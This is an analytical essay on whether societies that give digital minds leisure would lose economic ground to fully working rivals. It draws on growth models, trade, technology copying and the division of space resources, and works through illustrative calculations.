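The factory records and field trials mostly covered routine work, such as making fuse parts, typing and processing planning applications. None of them measured whether idle time helps people have new ideas. If it does, studies of weekly output would miss one of the main benefits of leisure.

Machine learning provides a rough analogy. In video games where points are rare, a program that learns only from its score may never find any. Developers have had more success by also rewarding the program for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that it explores even when exploring earns no points. But a program rewarded for novelty may get stuck watching random noise, which is always new. Developers keep the extra reward only if it improves later results, and they can have one program explore and then give every copy what it learned. So the analogy is a reason to expect competition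 to preserve curiosity during training, but it is little evidence about whether digital workers would get time off once trained.

How much hardware creative play would use depends on how many minds need it. Suppose researchers must play for half their time to have good ideas. If research uses 1 per cent of an economy's hardware, their play uses 0.5 per cent. If research uses half the hardware, their play uses a quarter of the total, which would be a lot of leisure for a fully competitive economy to keep. But the economy would not keep games that never led to ideas for the sake of output, even if the researchers liked those games best.

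### Play as a signal

Play that doesn't raise output might still survive as a signal of a mind's qualities. Bostrom gives several reasons to doubt this, and the most serious for digital minds seems to be that an auditor could inspect them directly. He notes that professional lenders already rely on bank statements and ownership certificates more than on designer suits and Rolex watches. Shulman describes how an operator could put copies of a saved mind through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing the software directly. Later copies of that saved mind would start with the same loyalties and abilities, so the operator would not have to repeat the tests for each one.

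Signals could keep some value between parties that refuse to let each other inspect their software, such as rival firms or states, but they would not have to be enjoyable. Bostrom wonders whether future displays would be more like the nightingale's song or the toad's croak. Either would fit the theory of costly signalling, which only requires a signal to be hard to fake.

### Whether efficient work would be pleasant

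A society without leisure would not necessarily be unhappy. Bostrom (2014), in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, warns against judging this by imagining how we would feel if we had to work constantly. Owners could adjust their emulations' moods directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery. If they wanted only the highest return, they would choose whichever mood made each worker most productive. An employer who found that cheerful workers did better could make them cheerful without giving them time off, so rest would lose another of its uses.

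It is unknown which mood would make workers most productive. People around the world rate their happiness at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, which might suggest that moderate happiness helps people function. But Bostrom notes that cheerfulness may have evolved partly because it made our ancestors more popular, in which case people may be more cheerful than their work requires. Joyful workers might also be more prone to fanciful ideas. In most jobs, a sullen or anxious concentration on avoiding mistakes could be the most productive attitude. He imagines a worker on a steep treadmill whose next break will come in 49 years, when it dies. If "joyful eagerness" turned out to be most productive instead, the same economy could be close to paradise, with emulations working in mountaintop palaces or beside lagoons. Pleasure and pain might eventually disappear from AI systems if some other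 form of motivation worked better.

None of these possibilities gives a leisured economy an advantage over its rivals, but they affect how much it would matter if the leisured economy lost. A world of constant work would lack games, friendship and most of the other activities on Bostrom's list. It would still contain pleasure if efficient work were joyful, but it would contain an enormous amount of suffering if efficient work were miserable.

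### How much leisure competition would keep

A competitive economy would give digital minds more rest as long as each extra hour raised total output. Judging by the munitions records, a humanlike mind that has to run continuously might get several free hours a day, but it might get almost none if operators can copy a rested mind for short tasks. Research and other work that depends on long experience probably falls somewhere between the two, but there are no good measurements for it.

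Rest up to this point is a cost of production, like the electricity that cools the machines, so it counts as productive use. A rival that eliminated it would produce less. Only leisure beyond this point counts towards the idle share, *u*, and it reduces the output that the economy can sell or invest. If output is proportional to the hardware at work, a society that devotes a fifth of its productive hardware to such leisure initially produces a fifth less than an otherwise identical society that devotes none.

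## Growth models: what idle minds cost over time

An economy that starts out producing a fifth less than its rival might stay a fifth behind, or it might fall further behind every year until it owns almost none of the world's wealth. Economists call a fixed percentage gap in output a level effect and a lasting reduction in the growth rate a growth effect. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) traces this distinction to Robert Lucas. Idle minds could cause either effect, depending on whether output can buy more of everything that production needs and how much of its output the economy spends on those inputs.

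The simplest case is two economies that do not trade, copy each other's technology or fight. They start with the same hardware and know-how. One puts all its hardware to work, and the other gives a constant share, *u*, to idle use.

### Machines that make machines

Suppose that production needs nothing except hardware, in a broad sense that covers computers, robots, factories and power stations. The computers run the minds, and the minds direct the other machines, which build more hardware of every kind. Let *K* be the stock of hardware and *A* the output of one unit of it in a year of work. If output is measured in units of hardware, *A* has a simple meaning, which Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. Idle hardware builds nothing, so output is

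*Y* = *A*(1 − *u*)*K*.

The economy spends a fraction *s* of this output on new hardware and consumes the rest. Each year a fraction *d* of the hardware wears out, whether it is working or idle. The stock therefore grows by *sA*(1 − *u*)*K* − *dK* a year, and dividing by *K* gives the growth rate:

*g* = *sA*(1 − *u*) − *d*.

With *u* = 0, economists call this the AK model. The fully working economy grows at *sA* − *d*, which is *sAu* a year faster than the other. Depreciation cancels out because it is the same in both. The difference compounds, so after *t* years the fully working economy has e^(*sAut*) times as much hardware as the other.

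The table gives invented examples with *sA* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, so the fully working economy grows at 40 per cent a year. Growth rates are compounded continuously. A ratio of 99 to 1 means that the working economy owns 99 per cent of the two economies' combined hardware.

| Idle share | Growth of the idle-share economy | Years until 2 to 1 | Years until 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 39.5% | 139 | 919 |
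| 0.05 | 37.5% | 28 | 184 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 7 | 46 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 3 | 18 |

None of these economies shrinks. An economy with an idle share of 0.2 falls to 1 per cent of the total in 46 years, but its hardware grows almost a million-fold in that time. In the terms used earlier, this is dilution without displacement. An economy would shrink only if its idle share exceeded 1 − *d*/(*sA*), which is 0.8 in this example, because its working machines could not then replace the ones that wore out.

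The value of *sA* is uncertain because no existing economy runs without human labour. According to *The Industrial Explosion*, robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology if AI did all the thinking. Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth*, an interview about estimates based on how much each industry buys from the others, reports a similar rate of roughly one doubling a year. Present growth is much slower. *The Industrial Explosion* notes that the most recent doubling of the world's robots, which did not build themselves, took six years.

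Counting doublings instead of years is therefore useful. If depreciation is small, an economy with idle share *u* doubles 1 − *u* times for each time its rival doubles. The rival gains a lead of 99 to 1 after about 6.6/*u* of its own doublings, or 33 for an idle share of 0.2. That would take 33 years if the rival doubled every year and about 200 years if it doubled every six. If better technology accelerated growth in both economies, the same 33 doublings would take less time.

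Growth depends on the product of *s*, *A* and 1 − *u*, so an idle share of 1 per cent slows growth exactly as much as cutting reinvestment from 50 to 49.5 per cent of output. Countries today differ far more than that in saving and productivity, so a small idle share would rarely determine which of two otherwise ordinary economies grew faster. An economy with an idle share of 20 per cent would keep pace with a fully working one if its machines were 25 per cent more productive.

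Idle minds slow growth less if other capital stays in use. Erdil and Besiroglu model AI workers separately from other capital, with output proportional to the number of workers raised to the power 0.7 and to other capital raised to the power 0.3. The economy buys both out of its savings. If the hardware and electricity to do one person's work cost $15,000, they calculate that an economy that saves at least 20 per cent of its output can grow by more than 30 per cent a year. Their model has no idle minds. If we add them, and a fifth of the AI workers are idle while the factories run as before, the growth rate falls by about 14 per cent (0.8^0.7 ≈ 0.86), compared with 20 per cent if a fifth of the other capital were idle too. To make up for the idle workers, the economy would have to save about 23 per cent of its output instead of 20.

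### When production needs something that cannot be copied

For most of modern history, investment could buy machines but not people. The standard growth model for such an economy is the one that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s. Output depends on working machines and on human labour:

*Y* = [(1 − *u*)*K*]^*a* × *N*^(1 − *a*).

Here *N* is human labour, including any technology that makes people more productive, and *a* is the share of income that goes to capital owners, about a third today. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, because the same number of people have to operate more machines. But wear and tear rises in proportion to the number of machines, so investment can raise the number of machines per worker only up to a point. After that, the economy grows at the same rate as *N*. Saving more makes the economy richer but doesn't raise its long-run growth rate.

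Idle use has a similarly limited effect. Suppose an economy with *a* = 1/3 shifts a fifth of its machines to leisure. Output immediately falls by about 7 per cent (0.8^(1/3) ≈ 0.93). With less output to invest, the economy accumulates fewer machines, which reduces output a little more, and so on in ever smaller steps. Output settles at (1 − *u*)^(*a*/(1 − *a*)) times its rival's. The exponent is 1/2 when *a* is 1/3, so the total loss is about 11 per cent (√0.8 ≈ 0.89). From then on, the two economies grow equally fast, so the leisured economy continues to produce about 47 per cent of their combined output.

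Economists have found the same contrast when studying taxes, which, like idle use, remove some output before anyone can reinvest it. King and Rebelo, in *Public Policy and Economic Growth*, report that a 10 per cent increase in the income tax rate can reduce welfare 40 times as much in a basic endogenous growth model, where saving affects the long-run growth rate, as in a basic Solow-type model. Choosing the wrong model would therefore matter much more than misjudging the idle share by a few percentage points.

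### Which case digital labour brings about

Digital minds would turn labour into something that investment can buy, and so remove the limit on growth in Solow's model. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that an economy which automates every task follows the AK model, with a growth rate equal to *sA* less depreciation, plus the rate at which technology improves. Trammell and Korinek reach the same result and argue that full automation does not require a sudden drop in robot prices, because as long as someone can build a machine that does all human work, rising wages will eventually make it worth building. Both papers also describe how a few tasks that are hard to automate could limit growth.

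However, machines may not need to do everything for idleness to slow growth. In a variant that Trammell and Korinek discuss, machines can make more machines unaided, but consumer goods still require people. Hardware then grows as in the AK model, and consumption grows at a fraction *a* of that rate. With the earlier figures and *a* = 1/3, an idle share of 0.2 slows consumption growth by about 3.3 percentage points a year instead of 10. The fully working economy would still consume 99 times as much as the one with idle machines after about 138 years.

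Hanson reached a different result in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). He divided the inputs to production into human labour, computers and all other capital. He chose cautious figures, under which doubling every input would raise output by only about 70 per cent. He assumed that population grew by 1.5 per cent a year, general technology improved by 1 per cent a year, and the price of computers halved every two years. In this model, the economy grew by 4.3 per cent a year while computers only helped people do their jobs. Once computers could replace people, it grew by 45 per cent a year and doubled every 18 months. If people kept a small set of jobs that only humans could do, it doubled every 27 months.

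This economy grows as fast as the AK examples, but its growth comes from advancing technology and falling computer prices, both at rates that Hanson assumes. Diminishing returns prevent extra investment from raising growth permanently, so idle minds would have only a level effect. Hanson did not include idle minds, but his figures imply that if a fifth of all capital stood idle and the economy reinvested the same fraction of output as before, output would end up about 53 per cent lower. If a fifth of the computers stood idle and all other capital was in use, it would be about 23 per cent lower. At 45 per cent growth, an economy with 53 per cent less output than its rival would stay about 20 months behind.

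Hanson assumed diminishing returns because he wanted steady growth and conservative estimates. He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. There, moving a tiny part of the economy's work from people to computers (lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.24) is enough to end diminishing returns, and growth accelerates continually. Idle minds would slow that growth, because they add neither output nor experience. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) has a similar result. Its economy eventually stops growing if the stock of capital is fixed, but when it accumulates both data and capital, each speeds up the other, causing runaway growth.

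Even an economy without human workers needs land, minerals and energy, which account for less than 5 per cent of income today, according to Trammell and Korinek. They show that if a fixed natural resource keeps a 5 per cent share, a fully automated economy behaves as in Solow's model, with the resource in place of human labour. But *a* is now 0.95 instead of 1/3, so the exponent *a*/(1 − *a*) rises from 1/2 to 19. An idle share of 0.2 then leaves the economy with 1.4 per cent of its rival's output. The table compares the eventual losses in these models, with the idle share applied to all capital.

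| Model | *a* | Output lost with *u* = 0.01 | Output lost with *u* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labour is fixed | 0.33 | 0.5% | 11% |
| Hanson's 2001 figures | 0.77 | 3% | 53% |
| Natural resources earn 5% of income | 0.95 | 17% | 98.6% |
| Hardware makes everything (AK) | 1 | Loss keeps growing | Loss keeps growing |

So a level effect can be almost as serious as a growth effect. It takes a long time to appear in full when *a* is close to 1. Suppose that technology improves by 1 per cent a year in the economy with a 5 per cent resource share, which makes output grow by 20 per cent a year, and that a tenth of the hardware wears out each year. If one of two identical economies of this kind began to idle a fifth of its hardware, its stock would be about 13 per cent of the other's after 46 years and would keep falling slowly towards 1.4 per cent. For the first few decades, this would be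 hard to tell apart from a growth effect.

Idle minds lower the growth rate only if output also pays for the new hardware. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes an economy in which AI can do all the work that growth requires, and output is proportional to computing power, as in the AK model. But Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a given rate, whatever the economy produces. If a fifth of it ran idle minds, output from computing would be a fifth lower in every year but would grow just as fast. Including research makes the loss somewhat larger, because idle minds make no discoveries either. With a common estimate of how quickly new ideas become harder to find, a fifth less computing for both production and research would reduce output by about 26 per cent.

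Restrepo's assumption might suit a single firm or a small country that buys chips on a world market, because the pace of progress there does not depend on the buyer. It suits an isolated economy less well, because that economy's own factories must supply every chip. In such an economy, digital labour would produce something close to the AK result, at least until natural resources became scarce. An economy that left its digital minds idle would lose 11 per cent of its output under Solow's assumptions, but in this case it could lose nearly all of its position relative to economies that used theirs.

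### Leisure paid for out of consumption

In the growth formula, leisure reduces productive hardware, and the economy reinvests the same fraction of the output that remains. But an economy could make room for leisure by cutting other consumption instead. Suppose an economy invests half its output in working hardware, spends an eighth on separate hardware for idle minds, and consumes the remaining three eighths in other ways. Its working hardware grows exactly as fast as that of an economy that invests half its output and spends the other half entirely on other consumption, even though a fifth of all its hardware eventually runs minds at leisure.

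More generally, two economies with the same technology grow equally fast when they have the same value of *s*(1 − *u*). If a fully working economy reinvests 50 per cent of its output, one that idles a fifth of its productive hardware can keep up by reinvesting 62.5 per cent. It then has 40 per cent less output to consume per unit of hardware than its rival. If it consumed nothing and reinvested all its output, it could idle half its hardware and still keep up. The largest share of hardware that an economy can leave idle for leisure without falling behind a fully working rival is therefore 1 − *s*, where *s* is the rival's reinvestment rate. This equals the share of output that the rival consumes.

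This room could be large. Erdil and Besiroglu treat saving 20 per cent of output as normal for Western countries and note that some East Asian countries have saved 40 per cent. Against a rival that reinvests 40 per cent, an economy could in principle idle up to 60 per cent of its hardware. But if the rival cares only about expansion and reinvests everything, every idle machine slows the economy relative to its rival. Some apparent consumption, such as defence spending, may also be unavoidable, which would further reduce the room for leisure.

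Leisure also holds an economy back much less if its total amount stays fixed while the economy grows. Suppose an economy sets aside a fifth of its initial hardware for idle minds, replaces those machines as they wear out, and never adds to their number. With *sA* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, it ends up with 75 per cent as much hardware as its fully working rival and then grows equally fast. If it had kept the idle *share* at a fifth, it would have fallen to 1 per cent of the two economies' combined hardware within 46 years. The existing population could therefore retire permanently, running at full speed, and the economy would lose relative size only once. Leisure reduces long-run growth only if it expands along with the economy, either because the retired minds demand more hardware as the economy gets richer or because new minds keep joining them.

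A lineage that owns capital is in a similar position. In the earlier example, a mind that never worked needed $8,760 a year to run at human speed. If it owns $1.752 million and earns 5 per cent, its living costs take up a tenth of its income. A working mind with the same wealth, and a wage that just covers its hardware, keeps all its investment income. If both reinvest what is left, the working mind's wealth initially grows by 5 per cent a year and the idle mind's by 4.5 per cent. The gap shrinks as the idle mind's wealth grows, provided it does not copy itself or raise its standard of living.

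Human leisure would matter even less. In Hanson's analysis, people who choose their own working hours work less once wages become negligible compared with their income from capital. Growth does not suffer, because machines do nearly all the work by then. People who live off their investments slow the economy only through what they consume.

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when the owners of machines and AI workers save enough of the income from those assets to maintain them and pay for further automation, without any savings from human wages. They call this point "breakaway". Automating another task can bring an economy closer to breakaway even if it reduces total output, because it moves income from people to AI workers. This result depends partly on the definition, which ignores workers' savings. It still shows why output alone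 is a poor guide to growth, since two economies that produce the same amount can grow at different rates if the income goes to people with different saving habits. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mainly on wages currently save less than those who live mainly on capital.

In this kind of model, idle minds add maintenance costs because their hardware wears out, and they earn nothing to cover those costs. Whether that slows growth depends on who pays, since a government could support them by taxing either income or consumption. *Growth Effects of Income and Consumption Taxes* (1995) finds that taxes on income from physical capital and human skills generally reduce growth. The effect of consumption taxes depends on how much less people work in response, and so on how the model treats leisure. If digital workers kept the same hours under either tax, a consumption tax would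 be better for growth because it would leave more of the economy's income available for investment.

The fully working economy thus grows faster only if it reinvests a larger fraction of its hardware's potential output. Working all the time makes this easier, because there is more output to invest, but does not guarantee it. A society whose minds always work but consume much of what they produce could grow more slowly than one in which a third of the minds never work. An economy that planned to take its leisure later might temporarily outgrow both.

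### How far the race can run

A compounding gap takes time to grow large, and a finite world limits how long growth can continue. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Sun produces about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 19 trillion times as much. Growing from one to the other takes a little over 44 doublings. If hardware needs a constant amount of energy and depreciation is negligible, the fully working economy doubles 44 times before it uses the Sun's whole output. In the same period, the idle-share economy doubles 44(1 − *u*) times. The leader ends up 2^(44*u*) times as large as the idle-share economy, which is 1.4 times for an idle share of 0.01 and about 450 times for an idle share of 0.2.

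Tighter limits would make the advantage smaller. Trammell and Korinek estimate that present energy use is less than one five-thousandth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, so energy use could double about 12 times on Earth. Land might run out sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so output could double about six times if it needs land in fixed proportion. By contrast, Restrepo cites estimates that more energy and more efficient computers could raise computing power from 10^21 to 10^54 operations a second, or about 110 doublings.

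| Limit on growth | Doublings | Leader's advantage with *u* = 0.01 | Leader's advantage with *u* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitable land | 6 | 1.04 times | 2.3 times |
| Sunlight at the Earth's surface | 12 | 1.1 times | 5.5 times |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1.4 times | 450 times |
| High estimate for computing | 110 | 2.1 times | 4 million times |

An economy that devotes 1 per cent of its hardware to leisure would therefore keep a substantial share of the total under any of these limits. If it devotes 20 per cent, its share depends heavily on how much room there is to grow. It might still hold 15 to 30 per cent of the combined hardware before either economy expands beyond the Earth, but only about 0.2 per cent after an expansion through the whole solar system.

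Depreciation makes the advantage larger, because an economy must replace worn-out hardware before it can grow, and replacement takes a larger share of the slower economy's investment. With *sA* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.1, an idle share of 0.2 would give the leader an advantage of about 2,000 times, instead of 450, by the time it used all the Sun's energy. More efficient machines would also increase the advantage if they allowed more doublings before the energy ran out.

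These figures describe the moment when the leader stops growing. Without depreciation and with *sA* = 0.5, the leader would reach that point after about 61 years. If the slower economy had its own star, it would keep growing, use all of that star's energy about 15 years later, and have as much hardware as its rival. The 450-fold gap would therefore be temporary, but the slower economy's output would remain a fifth lower permanently because a fifth of its hardware would still be idle. If both economies depended on the Sun, the leader would already have taken nearly all of the Sun's energy, unless an agreement had reserved some for the slower one.

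## Trade, copied technology and unclaimed resources

The growth models treated each economy as isolated. Real economies trade, copy each other's inventions and own parts of each other's firms, and they may one day compete for unclaimed resources in space. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines several of these connections and asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output without attacking anyone. Davidson compares countries that lead in AI with those that lag, so his argument needs some adapting before it applies to economies that choose leisure over work.

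### How an early lead widens

If two countries grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs never changes. Davidson thinks this would stop being true after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that automates physical as well as mental work. Countries could then use their output to buy labour, which would produce more output, and growth could become superexponential. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

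He illustrates the idea with the equation

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. An economy that follows this equation grows at the rate *kY*, so if it doubles in size, its growth rate doubles too. Output becomes infinite when *t* reaches 1/(*kY*₀). No real economy could do that, so the equation can only describe growth before some physical limit takes hold.

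Two countries with the same *k* follow the same path, one later than the other. In Davidson's example, the leader starts with 50 per cent more output, which at 3 per cent growth puts it 14 years ahead. The gap stays at 14 years, but once output doubles every two years, that is seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as the laggard.

Leisure can enter this equation as a lower *k*. Suppose, with invented figures, that two isolated economies each start with an output of 50. In the first, every mind works and *kY*₀ is 0.1. The second has an idle share of a fifth, which lowers its *k* by a fifth. After nine years the first produces 500 and the second about 179, so the working economy has about 74 per cent of their joint output. At 9.9 years they produce 5,000 and 240, and the working economy's share is 95 per cent, although the idle economy is by then growing at almost 40 per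 cent a year. Starting the two with equal output favours the idle economy, which would have started behind if they had equal hardware instead.

This economy takes 25 per cent longer than its rival to reach any given size, so its delay grows over time, whereas Davidson's laggard stays a fixed number of years behind. Under this equation, though, an economy that idles a fifth of its hardware but starts 25 per cent larger than its rival grows exactly as fast, and if it starts even larger, it pulls ahead.

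### Trading blocs and comparative advantage

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it tried to grow alone, the rest of the world could trade among itself and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest, and he thinks a country that leads in AI could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 72 per cent of the world total. The United States and its allies together already produce slightly more than half.

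A leisured country's position might therefore depend more on its trading partners than on how much of its hardware it leaves idle. If it owns a tenth of a bloc's hardware and idles a fifth of that, the bloc loses the use of only 2 per cent of its hardware. The country could keep its place if the members divided the gains from trade so that each member's share of output stayed constant, which Davidson thinks would be a natural bargain. The others might instead decide that they were subsidising its leisure and offer it worse terms.

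The theory of comparative advantage explains why a fast economy would want to trade with a slow one. Suppose an hour of machine time makes either 10 robots or 10 films in the fast economy, and either 1 robot or 5 films in the slow one. The fast economy is better at making both, but it gives up one robot for each film it makes, while the slow economy gives up only a fifth of a robot. If each film trades for half a robot, the slow economy can spend an hour making 5 films and trade them for 2.5 robots, instead of the one it could build itself in that time. The fast economy gets each film for half a robot instead of a whole one.

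Both economies gain from trade, but the slower one can still end up with a smaller share of their combined output than it would have had without trade. Suppose they start at equal size and would grow by 30 and 20 per cent a year without trade, or 33 and 22 per cent with it. After ten years, trade has made the slower economy 18 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, but its share of their combined output is 30 per cent instead of 31.

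An economy that does not use digital minds could keep its share of world income if it sold something that nobody else could make. For example, if buyers always spent a tenth of the world's income on its films, it would receive that tenth however few films it made, because the price of each film would rise as the rest of the world grew richer. Digital minds would make such a monopoly hard to keep, because a rival could train them to make similar films and then copy the best of them as often as it liked.

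Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that the slow economy can afford the energy it needs. The fast economy can build ten robots with the energy a machine uses in an hour, while the slow economy can build one. If both have to buy energy in the same market, the fast economy can outbid the slow one, whose films may not earn enough to keep its machines running. A slow economy that owns its power supply is much safer, and could even do better by selling the energy than by using it.

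No country today makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year, it would recover in about 19 months. It might never have to end trade, since the threat could be enough to win better terms. A leisured country that made something essential would also have bargaining power, even if few of its digital minds worked, but only until its customers learned to make the product themselves.

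### Copied technology

Davidson is most convinced by the objection that laggards can copy technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt technologies that already existed. He thinks even OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included a graph of how performance improved with more computing, made similar systems much easier for others to build. Companies in the leading country would also compete to sell their AI abroad, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are there. American AI systems might direct German workers in converting German factories to make robots, and many of the new machines would then be in Germany.

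To prevent this, a government would have to forbid some very profitable sales. Davidson thinks it might do so if a small group had seized power and wanted to dominate the world, or if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. Some companies already favour tighter controls. Anthropic warns that Chinese firms could catch up with or overtake American ones if the United States leaves loopholes in its limits on their access to computing power. However, a leading country that concentrates on keeping secrets may neglect to use its own inventions widely. A guest on a podcast from ECIPE (2025), a European trade-policy institute, argues that in past industrial revolutions, spreading technology through a country's economy mattered more than monopolising innovation in one new industry.

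Copying a rival's technology improves a leisured economy's machines but doesn't give it more of them. If it could adopt every improvement immediately and for free, it would always have the same technology as its rival, but only four fifths of its hardware would be at work, so it would grow at four fifths of its rival's rate. The table shows how many times larger the working economy becomes, assuming equal reinvestment rates and no depreciation. Without copying, each economy follows Davidson's equation separately.

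| Growth of working economy since the start | *u* = 0.2, no copying | *u* = 0.2, full copying | *u* = 0.01, no copying | *u* = 0.01, full copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| 100 times | 21 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 times | 201 | 4.0 | 11 | 1.07 |
| 1,000,000 times | 200,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 1.15 |

If the idle economy can copy technology freely, it avoids most of the extra damage from superexponential growth. The idle economy still falls behind because it builds machines more slowly. If technology alone drove growth, as in Hanson's 2001 model, copying would let both economies grow at the same rate, leaving only a difference in their levels of output.

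In practice copying takes time, and a delay leaves a country further behind when growth is fast. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) models poor countries that automate their work ten years after rich ones. A ten-year delay leaves a country's income about a quarter below the leader's if both grow at 3 per cent, but more than 80 per cent below if both grow at 18 per cent, the rate the model assumes under full automation. In the model, average income in the developing world after 25 years is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. The gap might later close, stay the same or keep widening, depending on whether growth slows and whether poor countries can copy ideas without buying expensive machines.

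The ten-year delay probably would not apply to a leisured society. Coefficient Giving attributes the delay to low wages, which make replacing workers pointless, and to expensive credit and unreliable electricity. A rich society whose minds liked to rest would have none of these problems. Automation might even appeal to it more than to its rival, since machines without minds could do work its people did not want to do.

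Some readers of Davidson's post thought he had overestimated copying. If AI made invention a hundred times faster in the leading country, while engineers elsewhere still needed months to reverse-engineer a product, the product would be obsolete before they finished. But copiers with comparable AI should be able to work faster too, and they would start with a working example. A leisured society could have the same digital minds as its rival and use fewer of them. If it rested a fifth of its engineers, copying might take about a quarter longer, a small handicap compared with a hundredfold one. If it rested nearly all of them, the readers' objection would apply in full.

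### Whether a leader would try

A bloc that outgrew everyone else would set a precedent that some of its members could later use against the others. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 can trade among themselves and leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Davidson doubts that fear of the precedent would stop a bloc with a common ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent its regions from breaking away.

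Differences in leisure would make it easier for a bloc to decide whom to leave out. A bloc that wanted to grow faster could expel its most leisured member, then the next most leisured, and so on. Any member that saw this coming would have a reason to cut back on leisure first, so the threat of expulsion could force conversion throughout the bloc even if nobody was ever expelled. In his 2026 interview with Forethought, Damon Binder discusses the related question of why competition makes it hard for countries to keep choosing low growth.

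Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort. If none did, a leisured country would probably still fall behind, but with access to its rivals' goods and most of their inventions.

A single company would be better coordinated than a country, but it would start much further behind. Davidson imagines a company that has $1 trillion worth of factories and robots and a monopoly on the best AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, so the company would have to double its holdings every month to overtake it within nine months. He thought this unlikely straight after AGI because he expected each doubling to take about a year. He later added that it was more plausible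 if the nine months began after AI had rapidly improved its own software.

The post leaves out military power, which one critic thought a serious omission. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either because both have nuclear weapons. Growth might eventually weaken that protection. In Forethought's January 2026 podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why twice a rival's output could mean a technological lead of 30 years, enough for military dominance. In the example with invented figures, the working economy reaches twice its rival's output after about eight years and four months, when the idle economy still produces a third of the total. A leisured society might therefore be in military danger long before its economy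 became insignificant.

### Owning part of a faster economy

A society can fall behind in output without falling behind in wealth if it owns shares in the economy that is overtaking it. The fully working economy in the growth models grew by 40 per cent a year, with a tenth of its machines wearing out annually. If it reinvests half its output, each machine produces output worth one new machine a year. If all the income goes to the machines' owners, they earn 90 per cent a year after replacing those that wear out.

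Suppose a leisured society owns 100 machines in this economy and none of its own minds work. It earns 90 machines' worth of income in the first year. Reinvesting 40 keeps its holdings growing as fast as the economy and leaves 50 to spend on leisure. That is enough to maintain another 100 machines at home, running idle minds, and to increase their number by 40 per cent a year. The society can therefore keep its share of the productive economy's wealth indefinitely, even though it produces nothing that others can use.

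This is the same balance as in an isolated economy that idles half its hardware and reinvests everything it produces. The leisured society still has to save. Foreign ownership only lets the work happen elsewhere, where there is more land or cheaper energy, or where the law permits kinds of work that the society would not allow at home. If it spent all its income, it would still own 100 machines after ten years, but its share of the productive economy would have fallen to less than 2 per cent of its original level.

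The arrangement also depends on the productive economy's firms and government. The fastest-growing firms might refuse to sell shares to foreigners. The government could tax their profits, and a 20 per cent tax would cut the amount that the leisured society could safely spend from 50 to 32. If the tax exceeded about 56 per cent, the society would fall behind even if it spent nothing. If the productive economy reinvested all its output, it would grow by 90 per cent a year, the same rate that the shares earned, and the leisured owners could not spend anything without falling behind. The owners also rely on foreign courts and police to enforce their claims.

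If American companies owned the robots in German factories, Germany's output would rise sharply, but much of the profit might go to America. Davidson leaves open whether American companies could capture most of the gains this way. He thinks German firms might keep most of the profit if several AI companies competed to supply their factories.

### The race for unclaimed resources

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argues that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by capturing the rest. A slower economy with its own star could catch up after the leader stopped growing, but these rivals could not, because the leader would already hold the energy they needed.

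The timing of the division therefore matters a great deal to a leisured economy. Suppose the two economies that each started with an output of 50 split the solar system in proportion to their output. The leisured economy would get half if they split it at the start, 26 per cent after nine years, and less than 5 per cent after 9.9 years. A leisured society that expects to fall behind should try to reach an agreement early, while it still has something to bargain with.

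Countries might not divide space resources in proportion to their output. Davidson does not know whether a country with 60 per cent of world output would get 60 per cent of the solar system or more than 90. In a podcast episode from November 2026, Forethought interviews him and Avi Parrack about why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service, about four times the country's share of world output. They also discuss the advantages of moving first, such as getting scarce orbital slots and building things in space from material already there. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, or by attacking launch sites. Dominance in space might also break nuclear deterrence, and Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do this but to hold back from using it.

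Governments already disagree about who may own resources from space. According to Global Security Review, the United States and Luxembourg were among the first countries to recognise them as property, whereas Russia objects that the Outer Space Treaty calls space the "province of all mankind". The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that the first countries to reach places like the Moon's south pole can gain influence over later access to them.

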